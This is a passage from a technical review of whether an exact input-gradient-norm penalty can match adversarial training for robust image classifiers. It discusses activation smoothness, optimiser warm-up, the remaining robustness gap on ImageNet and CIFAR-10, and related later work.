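Replacing ReLU with GeLU raised robust accuracy by 23 points for training with the penalty but by only one point for adversarial training. With either smooth activation function, the penalty was within three points of adversarial training on an ordinary convolutional network, so it doesn't require a transformer.

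Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the failure to jumps in a ReLU network's input gradient. Gradient descent relies on a first-order estimate of how each update changes the training loss. When the loss contains a quantity that jumps, that estimate can be wrong no matter how small the update is.

This explanation agrees with Etmann's analysis, in which the computed gradient omits any effect of switching units on or off. A comparison of gradient norms also suggests that the problem lies in the optimisation. A public ReLU ResNet-50 that others trained adversarially has an average gradient norm of 57, compared with 3,013 for an ordinary one. ReLU networks can therefore have small input gradients and be reasonably robust, but double backpropagation didn't produce one in this test.

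The ReLU result is less conclusive about weaker penalties. Clean accuracy of 16.94% shows that training went badly wrong, but all three networks used the same penalty weights and learning-rate schedule, and a ReLU network might do better with its own settings. ReLU networks trained with Finlay and Oberman's exact penalty reached more than 87% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, though with little robustness at 8/255.

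An activation function can be too smooth for adversarial training. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) varies the activation's maximum second derivative and finds the best robustness when it is between 4 and 10. The maximum is about 0.8 for GeLU and 0.5 for SiLU, so both are smoother than the optimum. Sharpening GeLU by a factor of five to twelve would bring it into the range. The best value could be different for a gradient penalty, because the penalty's weight update depends directly on the activation's second derivative.

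### The optimiser and the first few epochs

Smooth activations were necessary for good results but not sufficient. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that training crashed with a non-adaptive optimiser or with too high a learning rate during warm-up, the initial period when the rate gradually rises. This happened even in smooth networks once the penalty was strong enough to compete with adversarial training.

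This is unsurprising given the size of the penalty at the start. An ordinary Swin-B has an average gradient norm of 3,892, so the full penalty would begin at more than 70, compared with a cross-entropy loss of 6.9 for a network that guesses among 1,000 classes. At a norm of 37, the average for an adversarially trained Swin-B, the penalty is about 0.7. With plain gradient descent, a learning rate suited to the end of training could cause very large updates at the beginning.

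Adaptive optimisers such as Adam reduce the problem by dividing each weight's update by a running estimate of its recent gradient size. The Swin-B training used AdamW, a version of Adam with modified weight decay. The learning rate started at 10⁻⁵ and rose over five epochs to a peak of half the rate used for adversarial training. The penalty's weight also rose gradually over those five epochs.

These requirements may also explain the earlier disappointing results. A researcher who used ordinary gradient descent might have had to choose a weak penalty to keep training stable, and would then have found little robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues mention this possibility but don't report a full comparison of optimisers.

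### The remaining gap to adversarial training

On clean images, the two robust Swin transformers have derivatives of almost the same size. The Euclidean norm of the input gradient averages 0.31 in both, and the norm of the input Hessian averages 0.79 with the penalty and 0.75 with adversarial training. The 4.5-point difference in robust accuracy must therefore come largely from how the models behave away from clean images.

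Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues followed the straight line from each of 1,000 clean images to an attacked version. The gradient norm rose along this line in both networks, but faster in the penalised one, whose curvature also increased sharply a short distance from the image. The penalised network had a lower loss very close to the clean image and a higher loss further away. The researchers suggest that it overfits to clean images, meaning that its loss is unusually flat at exactly the points where the penalty measures the slope.

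The same difference appears at random points near the images. The linearity error that ELLE penalises was more than twice as large in the penalised network as in the adversarially trained one, although both errors were far below the ordinary network's.

One remedy would be to apply the penalty to other inputs too. Fine-tuning the penalised network for ten epochs on images with Gaussian noise raised robust accuracy from 51.66% to 52.04%, though the paper gives slightly different starting figures for what seems to be the same network. That gain is too small to interpret without repeated training runs. Applying the penalty to attacked images, starting from the adversarially trained network, gave a robust accuracy of 56.49% instead of 56.12% after one epoch, but lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points. It also requires the attack steps that the penalty was supposed to avoid.

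The penalty falls further behind the best fast methods on CIFAR-10. With a PreActResNet-18 and perturbations of 8/255, it reached 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack after 300 epochs, compared with 42.05% for three-step adversarial training. The penalty's clean accuracy was much higher, at 77.74% compared with 69.81%. Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured 44.81% under AutoAttack for N-FGSM on the same type of network after only 30 epochs. By Etmann's count, an N-FGSM step takes the same number of operations as a step with the penalty. The adversarial baseline was probably undertuned, and coming close to it is less impressive than the penalty's ImageNet result.

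### Penalising the direction of the gradient

Robust networks have input gradients that look like the image, with the largest values along the edges of objects. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between gradient size and edge strength was −0.44 in the ordinary Swin transformer and about 0.57 in both robust versions. To test whether this pattern contributes to robustness, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained for it directly.

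Their edge penalty uses cosine similarity to compare the image's edges with the input gradient of a class score. It reached 35.02% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 76.80% clean accuracy. The robust accuracy is well below that of the norm penalty but far above zero, which is surprising because the method neither trains on attacks nor explicitly limits the gradient's size. Training may also have made the gradients smaller, so the result doesn't prove that their direction alone improved robustness.

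The result depended on which gradient was used. Training with the loss gradient left the cosine at 0.00 after 27 epochs. Training with the absolute value of the class gradient reached a cosine of 0.96 in a ResNet-50, but accuracy under ten-step PGD was only 2.80%. That network had learned gradients whose signs alternated rapidly between neighbouring pixels. Taking absolute values removed the sign changes, so the gradients could match the edges without being smooth.

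*DeepDefense* (2025) instead aligns the loss gradient g with the input x and extends this alignment to several layers. If g = cx for some number c, a perturbation at right angles to x has no first-order effect on the loss. But an attacker can choose other directions. An L-infinity attack of size ε can still raise the loss by ε‖g‖₁ to first order, whatever the direction of g, so there is still a reason to limit the gradient's norm.

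### The result in the light of later work

Adversarial training is still the usual way to get robust ImageNet classifiers. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) studies four such networks, from a ResNet-101 to a Swin-L, all adversarially trained at 4/255. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured 59.56% accuracy under AutoAttack for a publicly available, adversarially trained Swin-L, eight points higher than for the smaller Swin-B trained with the exact gradient-norm penalty.

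In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained a transformer with a billion parameters on more than a billion images and reached 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255. The improvement over 51.58% is weak evidence about the penalty, because the network and the dataset were both far larger. But adversarial training has scaled to large models despite the number of attack steps it needs.

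The penalty's main advantage is that it needs less computation than adversarial training, but Wang and colleagues reduced the computation for adversarial training too. They pre-trained on small images with a single attack step, then fine-tuned briefly on full-sized images with three. With a ViT-B transformer on ImageNet, using one, two or three steps in pre-training made almost no difference to final robustness (52.5%, 52.6% and 52.5% under 20-step PGD). Reducing the pre-training images from 224 to 112 pixels on each side cut the computation by about 75% and lowered robust accuracy by only two points. The exact penalty saved 37% of the time per step and lost 4.5 points. These savings come from different networks and tests, and the penalty could use smaller images too, but comparing it with full-sized three-step training overstates its advantage.

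Three-step training is still a common baseline. *Generalist++* (2025) notes that adversarial training has seen limited use on large datasets because of the computation it requires, and uses three steps instead of ten in its ImageNet experiments. By combining ordinary and adversarial training, it raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 64.02% to 65.48% and its accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.92 points. The exact penalty could be useful when a method has to balance clean accuracy, robustness and training time in this way.

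On CIFAR-10, the penalty's 39.60% is far below the leading results. Even the model ranked 36th on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust models, reaches 59.53% at 8/255. That model uses a larger network and extra unlabelled images, so the comparison mainly shows how much remains untested. The ImageNet result still appears to rest on one research group's experiments. A replication with mixed precision, N-FGSM as a baseline and several random seeds would address the most important doubts.

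Later work on exact derivative penalties has mostly used smaller images. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) penalises a different norm of the Jacobian and reports better accuracy on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, for clean images and for images altered by attacks including FGSM and PGD. Applying the penalty only once every few training steps still beat the other methods tested and added almost no time. If the ImageNet penalty also worked when applied less often, using it on every fourth batch would reduce Swin-B's average time per batch from 1.85 to about 1.02 seconds, 37% more than ordinary training.
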